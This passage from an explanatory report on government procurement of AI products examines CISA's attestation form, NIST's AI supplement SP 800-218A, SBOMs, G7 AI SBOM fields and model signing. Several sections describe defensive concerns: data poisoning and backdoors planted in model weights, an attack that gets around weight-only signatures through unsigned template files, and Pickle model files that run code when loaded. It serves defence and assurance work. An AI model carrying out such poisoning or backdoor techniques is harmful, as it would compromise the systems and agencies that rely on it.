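The form's rule on continuously updated services refers to "changes to the software code", so a vendor that retrained its model every week without changing its code could argue that the rule didn't apply. The argument would help only a service built before September 14, 2022, because the requirement covered newer software anyway.

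An agency that downloaded the same open-weight model itself for free didn't need an attestation. *Update to Memorandum M-22-18, Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2023) defined open-source software as software that anyone can access, use, modify and share. Some open-weight licenses restrict how people may use the model, so those models may not meet the definition. They would probably still have been exempt as free, publicly available software, though agencies had to assess the risks of using them.

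An agency could therefore receive a signed statement for weights if a vendor sold access to them, but not if an employee downloaded the same weights. OMB's view that the seller is best placed to secure the whole product fits the example vendor less well, because that vendor controls the fine-tuning and the surrounding software but had no part in the original training.

### The form, clause by clause

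In the first clause, the vendor promises to protect "each environment involved in developing and building software." CISA doesn't define a build environment, so the text alone doesn't settle whether a cluster used to train a model counts as one. The case for including it seems good, because fine-tuning resembles a build and engineers often test their training code on the same machines. NIST apparently agrees. The SSDF gives development, build, test and distribution as examples of development environments, and in the AI supplement NIST added "AI model training" and marked the practice as modified. A vendor could reply that training wasn't on the list when CISA wrote the form.

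Even on the generous reading, the clause covers only the vendor's own cluster. Most of the model's training took place on the original developer's machines, and no one signs an attestation for those. The clause also applies only to development. The servers that answer the agency's questions hold a full copy of the weights, but the clause covers them only if the vendor also develops or builds software on them.

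The second clause concerns "source code supply chains", so whether weights are code matters more here. Arguably they are, because they determine what the product does. Some model file formats can also carry ordinary program code that runs when someone loads the file. But no programmer wrote the weights themselves, and a scanner for known flaws won't find anything in them.

NIST's supplement offers evidence both for and against treating model weights as code. It recommends keeping weights in "secure code storage", alongside other parts of a model. But it also gives weights a separate task, which it marks as not in SSDF 1.1. To make room for that task, NIST widened the practice's title from protecting "all forms of code" to protecting "all forms of code and data." These changes would hardly have been necessary if weights had already counted as code, so the form's references to code probably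 don't include weights.

The clause also covers third-party components, and the downloaded base model may be one. Young borrowed NIST's definition of a component as a "software object" that encapsulates some functionality, has a clearly defined interface and conforms to a prescribed behavior. A component is third-party if someone other than the producer of the finished product developed it. A base model has a function and an interface, since it takes in encoded text and predicts what comes next. But it fits the requirement of prescribed behavior badly, because nobody prescribes a model's behavior the way a programmer specifies what a function will return.

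The base model should probably still count as a third-party component. If it is neither that nor the vendor's code, the second and third clauses don't cover it, and the vendor could sign the attestation without having looked at the most important part of its product. If it does count, the vendor promises a good-faith effort to address its security. Fine-tuning complicates this a little because some methods change the original weights, which makes the result partly the vendor's work. Other methods leave the downloaded file unchanged and add a small separate file, so it is easier to tell who produced what.

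The third clause, on provenance, is easier to apply. The vendor can record where and when it downloaded the model, which version it got, and what data, code and settings it used for fine-tuning, but not what the original developer never disclosed. Because the vendor promises this only "to the greatest extent feasible", a record with little information about the original training data would probably still satisfy the clause.

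In the fourth clause, the vendor promises to check for vulnerabilities before every release and to run a program for outsiders to report them. This clearly covers flaws in the vendor's code, but the text doesn't specify whether a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards is also a vulnerability, or whether a new round of fine-tuning is a release. A cautious vendor would assume that both count, which is consistent with NIST's advice to include model vulnerabilities in disclosure policies and to retest a model whenever the company retrains it or adds new data sources.

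### What NIST added for AI

The supplement, NIST SP 800-218A, came out on July 26, 2024. President Biden had requested it in a 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST's project page still listed the document as final in April 2026.

NIST calls it a community profile, meaning a version of the SSDF with additions for a particular use. It covers generative AI and what the 2023 order called dual-use foundation models, large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety. Each task has a priority of high, medium or low. NIST also separates recommendations, which a company should follow, from considerations, which it should think about following. For example, NIST recommends allowing only indirect access to weights, but lists a ban on all human access only as a consideration.

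The task code PS.1.3 refers to the third task under the first practice in the group Protect the Software. PO stands for Prepare the Organization and PW for Produce Well-Secured Software. The table compares the tasks that matter most for AI with the SSDF and with the appendix to the attestation form.

| Task | Subject | In SSDF 1.1? | Priority for AI | In the form's appendix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
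| PO.5.1 | Separating and protecting environments | Yes | High | Yes |
| PO.5.3 | Monitoring how software behaves in those environments | No | High | No |
| PS.1.1 | Restricting access to code | Yes | High | Yes |
| PS.1.2 | Protecting training data | No | High | No |
| PS.1.3 | Protecting weights | No | High | No |
| PS.2.1 | Letting buyers verify a release | Yes | Medium | Yes |
| PS.3.2 | Recording and sharing provenance | Yes, reworded | Medium | Yes |
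| PW.3.1 | Checking data before use | No | High | No |
| PW.3.2 | Tracking the provenance of data | No | Medium | No |
| PW.3.3 | Training and testing on adversarial samples | No | Medium | No |
| PW.4.4 | Checking acquired components | Yes | High | Yes |

NIST recommends giving people and programs only the access they need to training pipelines and the model registry, where a company stores versions of its models. It also recommends monitoring both for unexpected activity. PO.5.3 extends this monitoring to anything in a development environment that hosts a model or its data, with alerts for risky-looking activity. The form is closer to this guidance than the table suggests, because its first clause already includes continuous monitoring of operations. Monitoring how programs behave on a build server might also have given SolarWinds a chance to notice SUNSPOT, although the attackers took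 care to stay hidden.

Two sets of additions deal with training data. Under PS.1.2, a company protects its data from theft and unauthorized changes and keeps monitoring it. Under PW.3.1, it checks data before use for signs of tampering and poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples that teach a model bad behavior. A company needs both, since secure storage doesn't help if the data was poisoned before it arrived. Under PW.3.3, it also adds adversarial samples, inputs designed to make a model fail, to its training and testing data. The example vendor's fine-tuning data may be small enough for employees to read much of it, but they can't read the original training data, which the vendor has never seen.

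PS.1.3 covers a model's weights and configuration settings. NIST recommends storing them apart from the training data, restricting access, and monitoring them for changes. For closed models, companies should also monitor for loss of secrecy. The example vendor has no reason to keep its downloaded base model secret, but it has good reason to detect changes to it. It needs to protect its fine-tuned weights against both changes and loss of secrecy.

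The possible extra measures include encryption, digital signatures, a rule that several people must approve an action, and storage on machines with no network connection. Offline storage could protect a backup copy, but a model that answers questions over the internet has to run on a connected machine. NIST lets the company choose measures that match the risk.

NIST also recommends keeping reward models separate from the main model and its data. A reward model scores the main model's answers during training, and the training process uses those scores to adjust the main model's weights. Someone who tampered with the scoring could change what the main model learns without editing its weights directly.

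PS.2.1 recommends releasing a model and its parts with digital signatures, or with hashes that work like fingerprints, and signing later changes. The vendor could check its download this way if the original developer had published a signature. An agency that uses the API couldn't, because it never receives a file to check. The form's appendix lists PS.2.1 beside the clause on code supply chains, but that clause includes no promise to sign anything.

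The provenance task, PS.3.2, covers the model, versions derived from it, and the libraries and pipelines used to build it. NIST is less demanding about the data. Under PW.3.2, a company tracks the provenance of its data when known and documents which data has unknown provenance. NIST lists telling buyers where the training data came from only as a consideration.

PW.4.4 probably matters most to the example vendor. NIST recommends that anyone who acquires an existing model verify its integrity, provenance and security before use, and scan and test it for malicious content. The vendor can scan the file for hidden program code and test the model on many inputs. But NIST warns in the introduction that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly. A clean scan is therefore much weaker evidence for a model than for an ordinary program, so the vendor would be unwise to promise that its base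 model contains no backdoor.

### Gaps that a vendor can't close

Companies can track the source code that defines a model's structure like any other code. But the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, at which point, NIST acknowledges, "limitations in tracking all aspects of collection, processing, and training arise." A company may have good records of the code, data and settings and still be unable to show which parts of the data caused a particular behavior in the model.

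NIST advises companies to follow secure practices fully where possible, follow them as far as they can elsewhere, and document any parts left uncovered. The example vendor's list would include the original training data, the security of the original developer's machines and any undisclosed training steps. This list might be the most useful document the vendor could give the agency, because it would show where the agency has to accept a risk or choose a different product. NIST doesn't tell companies to give the list to buyers, so an agency would have to ask for it.

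CISA's form has no good place for such a list. A plan of action includes a schedule for closing gaps, so it suits a company that hasn't set up multi-factor authentication yet much better than it suits the example vendor. The vendor can't schedule the arrival of records that belong to someone else and may not exist.

The profile, like the SSDF, excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems. It mainly covers how a company makes a model and builds it into a product, including how its code handles users' inputs, and covers much less of how the company runs the product afterward. The boundary is slightly unclear, since NIST also recommends restricting access to models wherever they run and logging their inputs and outputs. But an agency that relied on the profile alone would have fairly little guidance on the servers it uses. For those it would need, for example, a FedRAMP authorization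 or its own contract terms.

### Who is responsible for what

NIST expects several organizations to share the work. A model producer develops the model, a system producer builds software that uses it, and an acquirer buys that software. NIST suggests that the acquirer make an agreement with one or both producers, setting out who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest to its share.

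In the example, the organization that released the open-weight model is the model producer and the agency is the acquirer. The vendor is a system producer, but NIST counts fine-tuning as model development. The vendor should therefore probably take on a model producer's tasks for the training it does itself, since nobody else can protect its fine-tuning data or finished weights. Only the original developer could have checked the original training data before using it. The agency's main job is to decide which tasks it cares about and get a named party to accept each one.

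The original developer is the hardest party to bring into such an agreement. A vendor that downloads a free model normally accepts a standard license it can't negotiate, so it has to do the checking itself or tell the agency that nobody has done it. A vendor that pays for access to a closed model has a contract with the developer, though a small vendor may have to accept the developer's standard terms.

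*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) advises organizations that use cloud platforms to agree with the provider on who handles each task and how the provider will attest to its share. Typically, the provider would secure the buildings and hardware and keep its customers separate, while the vendor would control its own accounts and decide who can access the weights. Someone could therefore steal the weights with a vendor employee's password even if the provider had met all its commitments.

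### Has anyone made the AI tasks binding?

The attestation form predates the profile and never included PS.1.2 or PS.1.3. M-22-18 required agencies to comply with NIST's guidance "and any subsequent updates," and the profile could arguably count as an update. Even then, suppliers would have promised nothing new, because they attested only to the practices itemized in the standard form.

The SSDF doesn't include the AI tasks either. The December 2025 draft of version 1.2 adds nothing on weights or training data, and PS.1 still covers only code. Harold Booth is the first author of both the draft and the AI supplement, so this is unlikely to be an oversight. NIST seems to be keeping AI guidance separate from the SSDF.

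Because of this separation, a contract that cites PW.3 without naming SP 800-218A could refer to an empty entry. In the profile, PW.3 is the practice of checking training data, but in the SSDF it is a retired number whose contents moved elsewhere. A contract that asks only for compliance with the SSDF leaves out the training data checks, along with PS.1.2 and PS.1.3.

Individual agencies can still make the AI tasks binding. They can attach their own requirements to the form as an addendum, and M-26-05 leaves them to set their own assurance policies. An agency might require the example vendor to follow PS.1.3 for the fine-tuned weights and PW.4.4 for the base model, and to list in writing whatever the vendor couldn't verify. The agency would have to specify the measures it wants, because NIST's wording leaves so much to the vendor's judgment.

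That flexibility also makes public claims of conformance hard to interpret. NIST doesn't intend either the profile or the SSDF as a checklist, and expects companies to adapt or omit items. An AI developer could honestly claim to follow SP 800-218A after deciding that some of its recommendations on weights were too expensive. A cloud provider's claim to follow the SSDF might cover only its own software, not a customer's model. An informative statement would need to name the models and tasks it covers and list the omissions. A developer's silence isn't very informative either, because the forms in CISA's repository aren't public.

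NIST is working on guidance that could be easier to check. Agencies already know NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, and many have procedures for assessing whether a control works. A control overlay adapts that catalog to a particular technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a possible overlay for AI developers that would link the controls to the model artifacts and practices in SP 800-218A. An assessor could then use existing methods to test how a company protects its weights.

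The developer overlay depends on NIST having the resources to write it. As of October 20, 2026, NIST still listed it as a proposed use case in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST had renamed the project because of a September executive order requiring agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence."

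## What does a software bill of materials show about an AI system?

A vendor that follows NIST's provenance advice will have records of what went into its product. An SBOM is the usual way to give a buyer some of those records in a form the buyer's software can search.

### How an SBOM is made and used

Programmers usually generate an SBOM with a tool that identifies the components from files already in the project. Most programming languages have a package manager, a program that downloads the ready-made components a project needs. Programmers use a project file to list the components they want, often with a range of acceptable versions. Many package managers then write a lock file, which records the exact version of every component they installed, including those that other components need.

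What a software bill of materials lists depends heavily on which file the tool reads. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) tried two popular tools, Syft and Trivy, on Gym, an OpenAI library for training AI systems by trial and error. Gym's project file names 15 components, but both tools listed only five because they skipped every component without an exact version number. After the researchers generated a lock file, both tools listed 32.

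The tool saves its list in one of two common formats. The Linux Foundation proposed SPDX, and OWASP, a software security organization, proposed CycloneDX. Both are structured text that people and programs can read. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical file into three parts: the format, details about the SBOM itself (such as its date and the tool used), and the components. CISA advises buyers to accept any widely used format, so vendors can usually choose. A vendor can send the file with the product or let customers fetch it from a website or an API.

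The buyer then runs a scanner, which looks up each component in databases of known vulnerabilities. Each entry lists a component and its affected versions, and the scanner raises an alert if the buyer's version is one of them. Different tools may write the same component's name differently, so SBOMs also use identifiers such as package URLs, which put a component's source, name and version on one line. The supplier can add a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement about whether a particular flaw affects its product. For example, the supplier might explain that the product contains the flawed package but never runs the flawed part.

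### What changed in July 2026

The first official minimum contents, from 2021, had seven data fields. CISA and its partners replaced them on July 29, 2026, with a list of 17. The main changes are:

- Each component should have a hash, along with the name of the algorithm that produced it. A buyer that has the file can compute the hash again and check that it matches.
- The author should sign the SBOM digitally.
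- The author should give the generation context, meaning whether the list dates from before, during or after the build. A list made from source code can differ from one made from the finished program.
- The list should cover every component, including indirect ones. The 2021 version called only for the top level. With a full list, a buyer can conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect a product if the flawed component isn't there.
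- Where information is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or withheld.

The distinction between unknown and withheld information is especially useful for AI. The example vendor doesn't know what data the original developer used, but it knows what is in its own fine-tuning data and may prefer not to disclose it. An agency can therefore press the vendor about the fine-tuning data and skip further questions about the original data, which the vendor couldn't answer. CISA adds that buyers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential details.

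CISA's guidance creates no new requirements, and M-26-05 only allows agencies to ask for an SBOM in their contracts. A signature doesn't show that an SBOM is accurate, and CISA leaves checks of accuracy and completeness outside the minimum elements. It replaced a 2021 provision on tolerating mistakes, explaining that tools have improved so much that buyers "can expect SBOM data to be accurate." Recent studies of those tools suggest this is optimistic.

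### Weight files and cloud services

CISA's text is least clear about model weights, the most important part of an AI product. An SBOM "may exclude non-code files", although SBOM authors may include files that matter for security, such as configuration files. NIST's AI supplement seems to treat weights as data rather than code, so a vendor could leave them out and still claim to meet CISA's minimum.

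An agency could argue that a software bill of materials should list a model's weights, because CISA applies the minimum elements to AI software and counts AI systems among the possible components. The hash field doesn't settle whether weights must be listed, because CISA defines it as the hash of an "executable component artifact", and a weight file does nothing until a program loads it. CISA acknowledges that AI systems may have parts the minimum elements don't cover, but it refers readers to the G7 guidance instead of adding AI fields. An agency that wants the weights listed should put that in the contract.

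CISA recommends a new SBOM for every version or update, but concedes that for a fast-changing cloud service this could overwhelm the companies that make and operate it. Those companies also share responsibility for security, so it can be unclear who should act on a flaw. CISA suggests providing SBOM snapshots through an API and leaves more detailed guidance for later. The example vendor already sells its model through an API, so it could provide its current SBOM in a similar way.

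### The G7 fields for AI

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published its minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI. The group divides its fields into seven clusters, which supplement the ordinary SBOM fields. The French agency, ANSSI, expects the text to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). Germany's agency, the BSI, hosts an official copy.

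| Cluster | Fields | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM itself, including its author, date and signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole product, including its parts, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, training and license |
| Datasets properties | 10 | The identity, source and sensitivity of data used during a model's life |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
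| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

The model fields include a name, version, date, identifier and producer. The producer field can list several companies, so the example vendor could name both itself and the original developer. The description should include the model's lineage, such as the earlier model it was fine-tuned from. The license field should specify whether the weights, architecture, data or training process are open. The group gives the weights as an example of what to hash. This largely answers the question that CISA's general guidance leaves open, at least for agencies that ask for the G7 fields.

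For each dataset, the provenance field covers who created the data, where it came from, and how people collected, cleaned and labeled it. If a program generated the data, making it synthetic, the field should explain how. Another field covers sensitivity, such as whether the data includes personal information, copyrighted works or material related to national security. Datasets also have a field for a hash but, unlike models, none for the algorithm used to compute it. This looks like an oversight, since CISA considers the algorithm's name critical to making a hash useful.

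The infrastructure cluster has one field for software, such as firmware, libraries and frameworks, and one for hardware. The hardware field links to a hardware bill of materials, if one exists, so the example vendor would probably leave it blank unless its cloud provider had published one. Both fields cover what the finished system needs to run, so the original developer's training machines don't clearly belong in either, even though an intruder on those machines could have altered the weights.

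*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the guidance is voluntary, unlike some overlapping duties under the EU's AI Act. Many fields also accept a link or free text. A vendor can fill in the training field with a link to a model card (a developer's description of its model) and the security controls field with a few sentences about encryption. A person can read these answers, but a scanner can't do much with them, and the page behind a link can change after the sale.

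Some supporters of SBOMs for AI are disappointed with the group's list. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that a list can hardly serve as a minimum if it isn't mandatory. They consider fields such as security controls too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently, and they criticize the group for drafting the list without wide participation from industry and researchers. Without an agreed baseline, they argue, customers are unsure what to request and toolmakers are unsure what to build. SPDX and CycloneDX can already describe models and datasets, so what's missing is mainly agreement on what to include.

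### A sample record

Here is a shortened SBOM, in CycloneDX format, for the example vendor. Everything in it is invented except the two software packages. A full version would also include licenses, a signature, the relationships between components and probably many more packages.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-11-16T09:00:00Z",
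    "lifecycles": [{"phase": "operations"}],
    "manufacturer": {"name": "Example Vendor"},
    "component": {
      "type": "application",
      "name": "Example API",
      "version": "3.2"
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "example-tuned-model",
      "version": "3.2",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c...e41a"}],
      "pedigree": {"ancestors": [{
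        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "open-base-model",
        "version": "1.0",
        "manufacturer": {"name": "Original Developer"},
        "description": "Training data: unknown to SBOM author"
      }]},
      "modelCard": {"modelParameters": {
        "datasets": [{"ref": "tuning-data"}]
      }}
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "tuning-data",
      "name": "support-questions",
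      "version": "2026-10",
      "description": "Examples written by staff. Contents: withheld"
    },
    {
      "type": "library",
      "name": "torch",
      "version": "2.9.0",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/torch@2.9.0"
    },
    {
      "type": "library",
      "name": "transformers",
      "version": "4.57.1",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/transformers@4.57.1"
    }
  ]
}
```

The "operations" phase means the list describes the live system, and M-26-05 recommends asking for a list of this kind. "Pedigree" lists the model the vendor used to make its own, and "purl" is a package URL. Torch does the model's arithmetic, and transformers loads the weights and prepares the text.

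| The agency's question | Does the record answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the service use a package with a newly reported flaw? | Yes, if the list is complete |
| Which model did the vendor start from, and who made it? | Yes |
| Did the vendor add its own training data? | Yes, but the contents are withheld |
| What data did the original developer use? | No, the vendor doesn't know |
| Is the service running the listed weights today? | No |
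| Did anyone poison the data or hide a backdoor in the model? | No |
| Who can copy the weights? | No |

The hash is of little use to an agency that doesn't receive the weights file, because the agency can't check the hash itself and has to trust that the vendor computed it from the weights now in use.

An SBOM is much more useful for tracking flaws in an AI system's packages than in its model. If someone reports a flaw in torch 2.9.0, a scanner can find that version in the SBOM within seconds. A backdoor in the base model wouldn't trigger an alert until someone discovered it and published an entry identifying the model.

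### How accurate are SBOMs?

The agency also depends on the vendor's tools. Wang and colleagues ran six tools on 3,287 open-source projects written in C/C++, Java and Python, in October 2024 and again a year later, and collected 55,444 SBOMs. In the first round, average agreement between tools on which packages a project contained was between 7.84% and 12.77%, depending on the language. Accuracy for package licenses was below 20%. The problems persisted in the second round, and the new versions of the tools often produced different results from the old ones.

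Much of the difference between tools' lists comes from which kinds of components they include. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) compared three tools' output with the lock files of 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. On the JavaScript projects, cdxgen found an average of 98.72% of the components, Syft 43.78% and Trivy 32.71%. The low scores are mainly due to missing development dependencies, which programmers use to build or test a program but don't ship with it. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 components needed to run the program and none of the 4,930 used only in development.

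Leaving these out is reasonable if the buyer only wants to know what it is running. But attackers also target developers' tools, so a buyer worried about tampering would want the longer list. Current standards don't specify which list to provide. Prado and colleagues suggest marking each component's role so buyers can filter the list.

None of the three tools tested (cdxgen, Syft and Trivy) gave the supplier's name for any component, and only cdxgen gave hashes or the generation context. CISA's minimum now includes all of these fields, with "producer" in place of "supplier," so a vendor could miss part of the minimum because of the tool it chose. Without a lock file, Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM.

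Zhou and colleagues got much better results when they gave Syft and Trivy lock files from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects. The two tools matched each other and the lock files on every name and version. This is a good reason to use lock files, but the test was somewhat circular because the tools' output was checked against the same files they had read. The test couldn't detect components that were in the product but missing from the lock file.

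A product can contain many files that its software bill of materials (SBOM) doesn't account for. *Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026), a study of such files, cites earlier research on more than 3,500 container images, which are ready-to-run bundles of software. About half contained manually installed packages, and common SBOM tools missed 30% to 70% of those installations. The 2026 study itself found that 57 plugins for Jenkins, a program developers use to automate builds, contained a different version of a component from the one declared. A scanner reading the SBOM could detect a safe version while the product contained a vulnerable one.

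Model weights are probably easy to miss for the same reason. Engineers often download them as plain files or copy them from storage, so a tool that reads only package records won't detect them. The example vendor may need to add its model to the SBOM by hand or use a tool made for AI.

### How well do developers document public models?

Even a good tool can only collect what the original developer published. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) measured how complete that information is on Hugging Face, where many open-weight models are available. They ran an OWASP tool, which turns a model's public page into an SBOM for AI, on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each.

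The tool also scores each record for completeness. The average was 54 out of 100 and the best was 69. These scores are flattering, because 20 of the points are for basic formatting fields that the tool always fills in. The results for individual fields are more informative:

| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| License | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.40% |
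| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Information about training | 0% |

Some of these figures probably reflect the tool more than the developers. It is unlikely that none of the almost 98,000 pages had any information about training, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction limits may affect which fields appear. The lowest numbers are therefore weak evidence that developers are hiding something, but they show that an agency can't yet rely on an automatically generated record to find what a developer wrote.

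The dataset figure is more believable. If the example vendor chose a base model at random from this group, there is a better than even chance that the model's record would list no datasets. About 65% of models with a link to a research paper had datasets listed, compared with 35% of the rest. A vendor that expects to sell to the government could use dataset documentation as one criterion when choosing a base model.

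### Can agencies keep up with the alerts?

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). That is more than 300 a day. No agency could compare so many reports with its software by hand, so the increase makes a searchable list of components more valuable. It also makes the list produce far more alerts.

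Many alerts are false alarms. Zhou and colleagues checked 113 alerts from 16 projects by hand and could confirm only nine, a false alarm rate of 92%. Usually, the project contained a package with a known flaw but never used the flawed part. One Ruby project produced ten false alarms because it used a small piece of a large library, and the reported flaws were in other parts. The sample is small, and the researchers picked projects with fewer than 20 alerts, so the rate may differ for large commercial products.

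The results can also depend on the scanner. A literature review, *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), describes a comparison in which Trivy reported 309,022 vulnerabilities and another scanner, Grype, reported 43,553. Zhou and colleagues found that the two scanners closely agreed, with 5,555 and 5,615 alerts, when both used SBOMs based on lock files. Better SBOMs may therefore remove much of the disagreement between scanners, but they don't prevent false alarms about code that a program never runs.

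One remedy is to check whether the program ever calls the flawed function. This cut the 113 alerts to 42 without losing any of the nine real ones. But the check generally requires the program's code, which an agency buying a commercial service doesn't have, so the supplier has to do the analysis and send the result as a VEX statement. The agency then has another unverified statement from its supplier, although a narrow claim about one flaw is easier to dispute than a general promise to develop software securely.

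Agencies can also sort alerts by whether attackers are using the flaw. Clubic reports that the share of vulnerabilities attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Starting with those is sensible, but agencies can't ignore the rest, because attackers may exploit them later.

SBOMs don't yet work reliably even for their main use, which is finding the products that contain a newly reported flaw. In December 2025 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. Reddypalle and colleagues argue that the response showed there was still no established automated way to tell confidently whether a product contained a given component. An agency also needs an accurate software inventory to know which SBOMs to search, and the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation lacked one.

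If a scanner finds a flawed version of torch in the example vendor's SBOM, an agency can't update the vendor's servers itself, as it could its own machines. It can ask when the vendor will replace that version and stop sending sensitive questions until the vendor has done so.

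## Can a buyer verify where a model came from?

An SBOM can list a model's developer and its hash, but the vendor supplies both. Stronger evidence ranges from digital signatures to mathematical proofs about a training run, though the strongest kinds are expensive and rare. Most of this evidence is useful only to someone who has the model's files, which an agency using an API never receives. In the example, the vendor is therefore the buyer that can check the most, when it downloads its base model.

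### Hashes and signatures

Changing even one weight changes a file's hash, so if the hash of the vendor's copy matches the one the original developer published, the copy is almost certainly the file the developer released. This works only if the published hash comes from somewhere an attacker couldn't also change, because someone who breaks into a model repository and swaps the weights can also swap a hash listed on the same page.

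A digital signature avoids this problem because the intruder doesn't have the developer's secret key. The vendor can then download the file even from a website it doesn't trust. But anyone can sign a model, so the vendor has to decide beforehand whose signature it will accept.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes three kinds of claim that a producer can sign: that a model has a particular hash (integrity), that a particular process made it from particular inputs (provenance), and that it has some quality, such as a score on a test (property). The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the claim is true. If a claim is false, CoSAI's remedy is for buyers to trust that signer less in future. Signed provenance is therefore still a supplier's own statement, like the attestation form, but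 it is about one specific file and is much easier to hold the supplier to.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

A model release usually contains several files, including weights, configuration settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format, OpenSSF Model Signing, that covers all of them with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the format, and CoSAI explains the steps:

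1. The developer's signing program computes a hash for each file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, arranged in a standard way so that the same files always give the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature as a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
4. The buyer's program checks the signature and confirms that it belongs to a signer the buyer accepts.
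5. The program hashes the files on the buyer's disk and compares them with the manifest. If any of them differs, the check fails.

The developer can sign a model with a long-lived key, a company certificate or Sigstore. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate tied to the developer's online account and records the signature in a public log. A stolen signing key is of little use if its certificate soon expires. Short-lived certificates wouldn't have helped against the SolarWinds attack, though. CoSAI cites it as a case of leaked signing keys, but the attackers didn't need a key.

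CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It also recommends checking the signature after the download and again just before loading the model. If the example vendor checked only after the download, it would miss any change an intruder later made to the model on its rented machines.

Some developers sign only a model's weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack that bypasses this signature by using the templates and other small files that accompany the model, which people often edit after signing. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would block the attack. Open repositories rarely do this because their users adjust templates freely.

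### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models and tells users which identity or certificate to expect, but *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls signing "an experimental feature". Google built a prototype for Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets, that signs each model automatically during upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) presents this as a blueprint for other repositories. Automatic signing would take almost no effort, but a signature made at upload shows only which account uploaded the file, so someone who had stolen the account could get one too.

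Nobody seems to have published a count of OpenSSF signatures on Hugging Face. The nearest figure is old and measures signatures on commits (individual changes to a repository). *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that developers signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million Hugging Face commits in 2023, or roughly 0.1%, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. On Maven Central, a Java package repository that requires signatures, the share was 97.1%, which suggests that developers sign when they have to. Only 72.9% of the Maven Central signatures were valid, and most of the failures came from expired, missing or faulty public keys.

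Signatures are also useful only if someone checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking is still a manual step when servers download a model to run it. An agency could require the example vendor to automate that step and to refuse to start the service if the check fails.

### Files that run code when they load

A file with a valid signature may still be dangerous to open. Many developers save models in Pickle, a format built into the Python programming language. A Pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and the instructions can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can therefore make a model file that runs commands as soon as someone loads it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several other formats with the same kind of weakness.

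Safetensors, a newer format, allows only data in a fixed layout, so loading a file doesn't run any code from its author. GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers, restricts its contents in a similar way. Neither format makes the model itself trustworthy, because a backdoor trained into the weights stays intact when they are converted to safetensors.

Pickle is still fairly common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found Pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories belonging to OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Pickle's share of downloads may be higher, because the sample leaves out older models. *PickleBall* (2025) found that monthly downloads of Pickle models were still rising, and that developers who switch to safetensors often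 leave the old Pickle file in place.

Hugging Face's scanner had labeled 21 of the files "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected those by hand, along with 685 files that had no scan result, and found nothing malicious. This suggests that the number of "unsafe" labels is a poor measure of the number of attacks. It isn't evidence that the repository is clean, because they didn't inspect the roughly 8,800 files labeled "safe" or "caution", and earlier researchers have found malicious Pickle files in the repository.

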